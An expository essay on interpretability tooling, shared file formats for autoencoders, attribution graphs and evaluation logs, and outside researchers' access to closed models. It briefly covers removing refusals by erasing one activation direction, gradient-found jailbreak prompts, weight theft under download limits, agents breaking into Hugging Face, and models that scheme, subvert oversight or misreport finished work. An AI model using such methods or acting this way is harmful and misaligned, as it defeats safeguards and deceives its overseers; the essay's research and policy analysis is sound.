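Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only those with the highest scores. Mixtral, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. An instruction to set neuron 394 to 10 must therefore also specify the expert, because every expert has a neuron 394, and changing it has no effect if the router hasn't selected that expert. An interface can offer the experts' combined output under the usual name, as nnterp does, but for many questions the researcher also needs the router's scores. Dumas listed access to those scores as future work.

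Routing also magnifies small numerical differences. If the second- and third-best experts score 0.2501 and 0.2500, a rounding error of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert's weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of the old, rewritten Mixtral in which errors in the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002 when the model stored numbers in 2 bytes. Errors of that size are too small to change most answers, but they could matter in an experiment that looks for small effects. Leaving the weights unprocessed, as version 3 does by default, reduces the problem.

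**Fast attention code.** An attention pattern has one number for every pair of tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 patterns in each layer. For a text of 10,000 tokens, storing them would take

10,000 × 10,000 × 32 × 2 bytes = 6.4 GB

per layer. Fast methods such as FlashAttention avoid this by working through the text in blocks and never storing the whole pattern, so there is nothing for a researcher to read or change. nnterp users who want the patterns have to switch to slower code that does store them. Even then, nnterp finds the pattern by its place in Hugging Face's source code, and renaming one variable there could break it.

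Mamba and RWKV are language models that are not transformers. They carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, so they have no attention pattern. Larson describes TransformerLens's first support for Mamba as a rough proof of concept. The *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* for candle-mi, a tool written in Rust, explains that the tool uses TransformerLens's names for the parts RWKV shares with transformers and adds new names for the rest. A method that reads activations after each layer can work on these models, but one that traces which earlier word a token attended to cannot.

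Two ordinary transformers can also differ too much for an experiment to be copied exactly from one to the other. Layer 5 is almost halfway through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but less than a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. The three-neuron experiment used neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in Llama. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 neurons, so the last two don't exist there, and its neuron 394 has no particular relation to Llama's. To repeat the experiment, a researcher would have to search GPT-2 for neurons with a similar effect. A common interface makes that search easier to write, but the search may not find any.

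## Which results can be exchanged in a common file format?

A common interface helps researchers repeat an experiment on another model, while a common file format helps them build on a result without repeating it. Research groups that exchange files have to agree on the syntax, so that their software can open them, and on what the contents mean. A program can check syntax in seconds, but it usually can't detect that a number refers to the wrong layer or that two laboratories use the same word for different things.

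Researchers now exchange trained sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs (maps of the features that led a model to one output) and logs of safety evaluations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

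f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The weights W and the constants b come from training, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and σ turns weak features off. In Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, σ sets a feature to zero when its value is below that feature's own threshold.

Sharing these files saves a lot of work. One of the smaller autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B takes 2,304 activations as input and has 16,384 features, so its weights take up about 300 MB at 4 bytes each. Google DeepMind trained it on 4 billion tokens, whose activations at that layer would fill about 37 TB. Training the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

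Another researcher who wants to use the weights needs to know exactly which model they belong to. Gemma 3 4B comes in a base version and a chat version, and the newer collection, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), has separate autoencoders for each. The researcher also needs to know the exact place in the model. Both collections cover three places in each layer, and two of them, the MLP's output and the residual stream, produce vectors of the same length, so an autoencoder trained on one will accept values from the other without an error. Even "layer 12" is ambiguous, because Google DeepMind counts from 0 and uses it for the thirteenth layer.

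The training text also affects what an autoencoder's features mean. Lieberum and colleagues left the special token that marks the start of a text out of training, so their autoencoders' features for that token mean little.

The closest thing to a common format comes from SAELens, an open-source library. *SAE Lens* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as its maintainers. The library stores each sparse autoencoder as a folder with a weights file and a settings file. According to the *Usage Guide*, the settings include the model's name, the place in the model that the autoencoder reads from and the length of the training texts. The library can load any Hugging Face repository that carries its tag. Outsiders also use the layout, as dams2005 did in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a set for an open-weight reasoning model. Other layouts exist, such as the one used by EleutherAI, a non-profit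 research group. Its loader names a place `layers.10`, while a SAELens file would use something like `blocks.10.hook_resid_post`.

The future supply of such tools is uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has made fundamental research on them a lower priority, although it released a larger collection than before.

### A missing scaling factor

Activations in one layer can be many times larger than in another, which makes training awkward. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided the activations at each place in the model by a fixed number that made their average squared length 1.

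Suppose the number is 50, and a "sea animal" feature has a constant of −0.1 and a threshold of 0.2. Before any scaling, multiplying the feature's weights by the activations gives 20 for the word "whale" and 10 for "table".

| Word | Divided by 50, as in training | Scaling factor missing |
|---|---|---|
| whale | 20/50 − 0.1 = 0.3, on | 20 − 0.1 = 19.9, on |
| table | 10/50 − 0.1 = 0.1, off | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, on |

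Without the factor, the feature turns on for "table", and so do many others that should be off. This happens even though every weight in the file is correct and the program runs without an error message.

One remedy is to build the factor into the file by multiplying the constant and the threshold by 50, which gives −5 and 10. On unscaled activations, "whale" now scores 20 − 5 = 15 and stays on, while "table" scores 5 and stays off. The autoencoders in both Gemma Scope collections were rescaled after training so that users don't have to scale the activations. But someone who reads about the scaling and applies it again gets 20/50 − 5 = −4.6 for "whale", and the feature never turns on. Building in the factor also changes the strength for "whale" from 0.3 to 15, so strengths from two collections can be compared only if both use the same convention.

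SAELens had the same problem. Its changelog, as reproduced by the software-security service Safety CLI, lists a change that saves the estimated factor with each checkpoint and removes it once the weights incorporate it. Before that change, checkpoints saved mid-training presumably lacked the factor.

The default weight processing in older versions of TransformerLens can cause a similar error. The SAELens guide warns that it "may break your SAE", because most autoencoders were trained on unprocessed activations. A simple check is to count the features active on each token. According to Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, each autoencoder comes with a settings file that gives the usual count, typically 30 to 60 for the recommended setting. A count of 5,000 suggests a scaling error.

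### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model got from one prompt to one output. To make one, researchers use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. This lets them follow a few active features through the model instead of thousands of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's paper on the method, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the transcoders' errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

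In the toy example of the whale, the score for "no" was 4. Suppose a "mammal" feature has a strength of 2 and adds 1.25 to the score per unit of strength, for a total of 2.5. A "breathes air" feature adds 0.5. Together they account for 3, and the transcoder has missed the remaining 1. The graph assigns that 1 to an error node, which keeps the total correct. But nobody can trace an error node back to the prompt, so a quarter of the score is unexplained.

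The errors can be large. The paper reports that when features replaced all the MLPs, the model's output matched the original model's in only about half of cases.

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with the non-profit Decode Research to write circuit-tracer, an open-source tool for making these graphs. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced it in May. The tool calculates the effects, removes the weak ones and writes the rest to a file in JSON, a common text format. The Neuronpedia website displays these files and also accepts graphs from other tools and models.

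### The published graph format

Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives the full specification, along with a form that checks a file against it. A graph file has four required parts:

| Part | Required fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | `slug`, `scan`, `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` | the graph's name, the model, and the prompt as text and as tokens |
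| `nodes` | `node_id`, `jsNodeId`, `feature`, `layer`, `ctx_idx`, `feature_type`, `clerp` | two identifiers, the feature's number, its layer, the token's position, the kind of node and a human-readable label |
| `links` | `source`, `target`, `weight` | the two nodes an edge joins and the size of the effect |
| `qParams` | none | the nodes a viewer has selected or grouped |

This is enough to draw a graph but not always enough to interpret it. Feature 253 is an entry in one particular transcoder, yet the fields that identify the transcoder are optional. Error nodes are also optional, so the file would still be valid if someone deleted them all, along with their edges, and a reader might think the features explained everything.

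The pruning settings are also optional, and missing nodes are hard to interpret without them. With the example threshold of 0.8, the software keeps the smallest set of nodes that carries at least 80% of the total influence. If four nodes carry 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, it keeps the first three. A reader who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a missing node had no influence or 10% of the total.

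Even the feature number can have two meanings. If Neuronpedia is to supply the feature descriptions, the file must combine the layer and the feature's position into one number:

number = (layer + position) × (layer + position + 1) / 2 + position

If the researcher hosts the descriptions, the number only identifies a file on the researcher's server. The specification's sample values describe feature 253 in layer 0. A program that decoded 253 with the formula would get feature 0 in layer 22, since 22 × 23 / 2 + 0 = 253. The file would open, but the reader would see a description of the wrong feature.

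Optional fields can be added to the format without invalidating existing graphs. A team at Fudan University extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the new kind of node, which the specification now supports with optional fields. But a graph file has no standard field for the version of the specification it follows, which may cause problems if a required field changes.

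There is good evidence that people build on each other's files here. Neuronpedia generates graphs for Gemma 2 2B using a tool that Anthropic's fellows wrote and transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a project described on the forum LessWrong, fetched such graphs through Neuronpedia and tested their features on varied prompts. This exchange works partly because everyone involved uses the same small model and transcoders.

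### Evaluation logs and agent transcripts

A safety evaluation might give a model 100 harmful requests and count how many it carries out. The published result is often a single percentage, but anyone who wants to check it needs the requests, the model's answers and the grader's decisions.

Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes all of this to a log. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes two formats for the log, plain JSON and a compressed form that is typically an eighth of the size. AISI advises people to read both through its own software, which can also convert the compressed form to JSON. For an agent, the log contains the whole transcript, including the commands it ran and their results.

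Other toolmakers have adopted the format. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, converts Inspect logs for use in Docent, its tool for examining agent transcripts.

A transcript is often more useful than the score to researchers who didn't run the test, because they can use it to study questions the test wasn't designed for. Someone studying deception could search transcripts from a coding test for agents that claimed to have finished work they had not done.

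UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists log fields for the grader's name and settings, but the code for a custom measure may be in a separate file. Recalculating the score can then require running someone else's code, which AISI warns users to do only for logs they trust. The log also records the version of the evaluation's code and whether that code had changes that weren't saved as a new version. If it did, the version number doesn't identify the code that ran.

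### Why two scores on one test differ

Meta's LLaMA 65B has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7% and 48.8%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the programs that ran the test, HELM and lm-eval-harness. Such programs can differ in how they determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. One might compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers, which tends to favour short answers.

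Sampling can matter even more. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts scores 20% if the test allows one attempt, but 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if it allows five and counts the best.

The results of a safety test depend heavily on which responses the grader counts as harmful. Suppose a model refuses 75 of 100 harmful requests, answers 10 in full and gives partial instructions with a warning for the other 15. A grader that counts only full answers reports 10% harmful responses, and one that also counts partial instructions reports 25%.

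Both Inspect and Every Eval Ever, a shared format for results from many programs, have fields that would reveal these differences:

| Difference | Inspect | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | `plan`, and each sample's `input` and `messages` | each sample's `input` |
| Sampling | `model_generate_config`, `epochs`, `epochs_reducer` | `generation_config` |
| Grader | `scorers` | `metric_config` |
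| Questions used | `dataset` and its `sample_ids` | `sample_hash` |

The last row matters because examples with the same identification number can be different. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared each answer's score with the official one. In a test of matching product descriptions, both versions had 1,000 examples with the same identification numbers, but none of the examples were the same. A data-handling library had changed the order of its rows between versions, so the same random seed picked different products. Matching them by number would have paired unrelated questions. Every Eval Ever avoids this with `sample_hash`, a code calculated from the text of the question and its correct answer, which changes if either does.

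Some disagreement is harmless because random sampling alone can produce it. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall that deliberately uses random sampling, the scores agreed about 92% of the time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 4% for every question, they agree about 92% of the time.

In another test, all the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which the program treated as a signal to stop. Batzner and colleagues could see in the shared format that the answers were empty, but they had to go back to HELM's own files to learn why.

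### A common format for scores

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Converters turn logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness into its format, and contributors have written other converters for public leaderboards. The format stores individual answers in an optional second file. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results.

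The coalition accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, so the fields needed to explain disagreements between scores are often empty. About 99% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 source formats equally, only 23% of records included the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website about research papers, and many papers never included these details. For now, the collection is mostly useful for finding published scores, and only a small part of it can be used to explain why they differ.

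The same model can also appear under more than one name. The collection's list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 610 and 604 results. Both entries are valid, but a program that counts names will count this model twice, so the reported total of 22,235 models is probably too high.

People outside the project have started using the format. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* shows that developers of this website-building program chose it for their own AI tests. The format rejects unknown top-level fields, so they put Drupal's data in a free-form section called `additional_details`. Other tools can open these files but can't interpret the extra fields. Batzner and colleagues also cite a study of benchmarks that used their data, but it is weaker evidence of demand because it shares several authors with Every Eval Ever.

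Sharing results saves only a modest amount per score on simple tests. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate for rerunning everything is about $221,000, or 96 cents per result. Agent tests cost far more. A full run of CocoaBench, which tests agents on varied digital tasks, cost between $111 and $342. Sharing therefore saves most on agent transcripts, but the format supports only some of the setups that safety researchers care about. Reviewers asked about tests in which several models work together, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* leaves these for a later version.

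### When two features are the same

Two laboratories can check that they used the same question by comparing hashes of its text, but features have no comparable identifier. If a laboratory trains the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, feature 253 in one file has no particular relation to feature 253 in the other. A feature number is therefore meaningful only with the file that defines it, whereas a mask maker could print a rectangle from a CIF file without knowing which program had drawn it.

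The word "feature" is ambiguous. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts a model may use, but many other researchers call both "features". An autoencoder's features help reconstruct a model's activations, while a transcoder's help predict an MLP's output. Two files might therefore both contain a feature labelled "mammal", with one representing information in the model's activations and the other a step in its computation. The label wouldn't show this difference, because it is only someone's summary of the texts that activate the feature.

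Researchers can compare features directly when the features come from the same model. When McDougall and colleagues built autoencoders that span several layers, they measured how closely the direction an early feature writes matches the direction a later feature reads, to avoid selecting near-duplicates. They also released some autoencoders in several versions that differ only in their random starting point, so others can test how many features reappear across them.

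Two models have no common set of directions, so researchers have to compare their features by what activates them. Suppose two features are each active on 100 of the same 10,000 words. If they were unrelated, they would overlap on about one word by chance. An overlap of 60 would show a strong connection, but each feature would still be active on 40 words where the other is not, and those might be the cases that matter for safety.

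Publishing a few worked examples with every file partly solves this problem. Neuronpedia's format for feature descriptions already requires sample texts, with the feature's strength on each token. Another researcher can run the same texts and compare the numbers, as long as each sample includes all the text that came before it when the model first processed it. In the toy example of the missing factor, the published strength for "whale" would be 0.3 and the other researcher would get 19.9.

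## Can outside researchers study closed models without receiving the weights?

The tools and file formats described so far mostly work with models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model could offer researchers a service like NDIF without releasing the weights. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead invited a few teams into their offices.

### A ladder of access

Developers can let outsiders in by degrees. Each step up this ladder allows new kinds of study and adds a new risk:

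| Access | A study it permits | A risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | counting how often a model carries out harmful requests | users find prompts that get around the safeguards |
| Token probabilities | measuring how close a refusal came to being an answer | the numbers reveal something about the last layer's weights |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | testing whether a harmful ability comes back after a little training | a user removes the safety training |
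| Reading and changing activations through a service | testing whether a model keeps track of a user's politics | someone works out weights from the results |
| Full weights | any experiment the researcher can afford | anyone who copies the weights can keep them for good |
| Work inside the company | checking whether training rewarded deception | trade secrets and private data reach outsiders |

Token probabilities let outside researchers detect rare behavior with far fewer queries than text alone. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, a researcher who sees only text would have to repeat the request about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once. A researcher who also sees the probabilities can learn from a single run that the first word of a compliant answer had a 0.1% chance.

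In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a level of access between text-only ("black-box") and full ("white-box") access. With this "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. They say this allows every technique that full access allows, including fine-tuning and interpretability. If they are right, outside researchers can run the same kinds of experiments without receiving the weights, though less conveniently. They also say that nobody yet knows how to build a service that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once.

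Working inside the company gives researchers documents, source code, training data and conversations with staff. This doesn't quite fit on the same scale as other kinds of access, because a team could have all of it and still be unable to change the model's activations, while a remote user of a service like NDIF could change any activation without knowing what the model was trained on.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed giving researchers the least access that is sufficient for their work. This rule is sensible for an audit with a fixed list of questions, but it suits exploratory research less well, because researchers often don't know what access they need until they have seen the first result. A researcher who notices an odd refusal might want token probabilities next, and then activations. This takes an afternoon with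 an open-weight model, but it would take months if each step required a new application and a month's wait.

### What text alone leaves out

Tests of a model's output can show that a failure exists, but they can't show that it doesn't. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all look fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 0.3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 1,000 tests will find no failures. So a clean result on 1,000 tests can't rule out a failure rate a little below 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 failures a day for a service that answers a million requests daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the failure depends on a rare phrase, the tests may never include that phrase.

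Auditors can search for failures more efficiently if they can see gradients, which measure how much a score would change if each value in the computation changed slightly. A 20-token prompt with 128,000 possible tokens at each position allows about 2.56 million single-token changes. Instead of trying these one by one or guessing, an auditor with gradients can roughly rank them all from one run. Casper and colleagues add that these searches find prompts that look like gibberish, which people would be unlikely to try.

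An auditor who sees only text also can't tell the model's behavior apart from the effects of the software around it. A filter may block a harmful answer before the auditor sees it. The system then looks safe, even if the company's own staff might be using the same model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, to illustrate what auditors gain from access to activations. An auditor limited to text can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals and report that they look alike. An auditor with access to activations can also train a probe to detect whether the user has revealed their politics. If the probe fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, because its activations don't appear to encode that information.

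A probe result is better evidence than a list of similar answers, but it has limits. A probe that is too simple can miss information the model contains. Even when a probe succeeds, it shows only that the model represents the user's politics. Researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information.

### Replies to the argument

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output tests as the minimum for an informative audit because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues never proposed dropping output tests, so the two positions are compatible. The disagreement is about when to ask for deeper access, which seems to depend on the claim the audit is supposed to support. Text output is enough to show that a model often gives bad medical advice,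 but not that it would never sabotage its developer's work.

Critics can fairly object that interpretability isn't yet good enough to support claims of the second kind either. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods are imperfect, and the transcoders in Anthropic's circuit-tracing work reproduced the original model's output only about half the time. Today, deeper access is easier to justify for finding problems than for certifying that there are none.

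By 2026, the debate had shifted from access to a model's internals to access to the company itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming against their developers, argued for placing outside evaluators within companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which access to activations would not reveal. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

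### What developers stand to lose

Developers' most obvious worry is theft of the weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous if misused. But a service that lets outside researchers study a closed model could do harm even if no weights are stolen.

Letting outside researchers study a closed model could reveal trade secrets even if they never receive the weights. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A service like NDIF would reveal some of this immediately, because NNsight first shows researchers the names and sizes of all the model's parts. A developer could expose only a few layers under neutral names, but researchers would then struggle to compare the model with others.

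Privacy is a problem mainly when researchers work inside the company. Those who study how a model misbehaves in real use will want records of that use, which may contain customers' conversations. A remote service that runs only the researcher's own prompts avoids this problem, except where the model has memorized private text from its training data.

Knowledge of the internals can also help people misuse a model. Researchers have found that erasing a single direction in the activations of open-weight models can remove most of their refusals. This method requires access to the activations, so a service could watch for it. A prompt found with gradients is harder to contain, because anyone can type it into the public version. But keeping the internals secret gives only partial protection. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed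 models, were first developed on open-weight models.

Staff time is another valid objection. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months of testing, so outsiders need the developer's code and often the developer's help. If 200 groups each needed five hours of an engineer's time, that would be 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. This is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the company can least spare the engineers who know the model best.

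Outside researchers are also targets for attack. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. RUSI, a British defence think-tank, set up a taskforce of developers, evaluators and security specialists to study such risks, and describes it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

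These concerns justify taking precautions more than refusing outside researchers access. Companies already trust thousands of employees with the same secrets, and Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than outside researchers, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

### Would a download limit protect the weights?

In the 2024 memo, Bau addressed the fear of theft by proposing a limit on how much data leaves the host's machines. Researchers need only small results, but stealing the entire model under such a limit would take so long that a vigilant host would notice.

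A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2,000 GB. A user limited to downloading 1 GB a day would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to download the whole model, but 100 users working together would need only 20 days. A thief could also round the weights to half a byte each before sending them out, and the stolen copy would still work fairly well.

| Limit | Time to take 2,000 GB | Time to take 500 GB after rounding |
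|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day, one user | 2,000 days | 500 days |
| 1 GB a day each, 100 users | 20 days | 5 days |
| 5.5 GB a day for the whole service | 364 days | 91 days |

A limit on each user is therefore weak protection if accounts are easy to get. Bau wanted a stricter limit, under which theft would require the combined downloads of all users for "many months or years". The last row meets that standard, or nearly meets it if the thief rounds the weights. But 5.5 GB a day shared among 1,000 researchers gives each only 5.5 MB a day.

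Some researchers could work within that allowance, since the three-neuron experiment returns only about 1 MB. A simple probe for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 weights and takes up 33 KB, so a researcher could download more than 160 a day. Downloading raw activations would not be feasible, since those from all layers for a single token come to about 4 MB. A small sparse autoencoder of 300 MB would use up 55 days' allowance. Autoencoders would therefore have to stay on the host's machines, and other laboratories could use them only there, which would defeat much of the purpose of a common file format.

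The limit also has to apply to the right data. Casper and colleagues write that forbidding the release of weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. A small subset of the weights is fairly harmless, and a user can work out weights from other data. For example, if a user can see that an activation is 3 and that its product with a hidden weight is 6, the weight must be 2. Even ordinary outputs carry some information about the weights, because the last layer's weights affect every set of token scores. A host can reduce the leak by returning fewer numbers or rounding them, but this makes the data somewhat less useful to researchers.

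Imitating a model takes far less data than copying its weights. A rival could train another model on a billion tokens of the first one's answers, which come to about 4 GB of text. No practical download limit prevents this, but paying customers can already do it, so it is hardly a reason to shut out researchers.

Bau's idea works if the host limits the total amount of data that can leave, enforces that limit on the network itself so that a hacked account can't switch it off, and lets researchers do nearly all their analysis on its machines. Anthropic adopted a version for its own security in 2025, when it began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

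### Locked rooms and secure enclaves

A developer can also let researchers work with the model at its own site. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms where auditors could use the weights without taking anything away. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. On-site work is more flexible than a remote service, but it is expensive and excludes anyone who can't move to San Francisco for a few months.

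A secure enclave is a locked room built into a chip. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read, and some recent GPUs support it. Enclaves are useful when each side has something to hide. The developer wants to protect the weights, and the evaluator wants to protect the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. An evaluation would go roughly like this:

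1. The two sides agree on a program that runs the questions through the model and returns only a score.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it, calculated from the code.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint and then sends its secret in encrypted form, with a key that works only inside the enclave.
4. The program runs, and the score is the only thing that comes out.

The fingerprint proves which program ran, but not that the program is harmless. If both sides approve code that leaks weights through its results, the enclave will still run it. Approving each program in advance also slows down exploratory research. One remedy that Casper and colleagues describe is to have auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then run the finished tests on the real ones.

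OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. For now, enclaves are promising for fixed tests but can't replace a research service. The arrangements developers announced in autumn 2026 rely on company offices and laptops.

### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside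 the banks they supervise.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
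|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | six staff | six staff for four months | staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | risks from Anthropic's models | whether models try to subvert human control | whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar faults |
| What they see | internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | a handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
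| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Other limits | no veto over findings | remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

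OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Transluce takes no payment and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI turned down. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the findings that can't be made public.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's task is the closest to interpretability research, since its staff will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with their own tools. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what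 it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

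Von Arx's complaint about conversations is probably the most serious, because records contain only what a company chose to write down, and an employee can tell an evaluator which records to ask for.

### What evaluators may publish

METR's two reports on Anthropic from 5 November show the benefits and drawbacks of deep access. Anthropic had concluded that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, after seeing a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That judgement depended on evidence about how Anthropic works, so an outsider limited to text output could not have reached it.

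Readers can't check it very well, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had affected them. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts would want to see that evidence and argue about it, but they can't.

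Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that transparency matters more for AI than for banking. The public can trust a bank examiner's conclusions without seeing the books because the examiner applies settled accounting rules. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop such standards if it has to rely on the private judgement of a few people.

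Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't expel its examiners. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, presses this point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and also thinks METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Still, METR published a disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which suggests it can be at least some check on the company. A more damaging finding would be a stronger test of its independence.

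### A few teams or many researchers

Embedded teams and an open service suit different questions. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting oversight, and whether models have tried to subvert it during internal use. Only people with access to the company's records can answer these questions, so a remote service would not help, however many of a model's layers it exposed.

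An embedded team can't replace a research community. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve members between them, while NDIF's online discussion group has more than 1,200. If one in a hundred researchers has a useful idea about a strange behaviour, a group of 1,200 will probably produce about twelve, while a group of twelve will most likely produce none (0.99¹² ≈ 89%). The true gap is smaller because the evaluators are far more expert than the average member of a discussion group. But they have also agreed in advance what to look for, so they are less likely to find something unexpected.

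Repeating an experiment is even harder. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require the weights. A reader who doubts one of Transluce's findings will not be able to rerun the test on the same model with the same raw reasoning, though they could use NDIF to rerun a test on an open-weight model in an afternoon.

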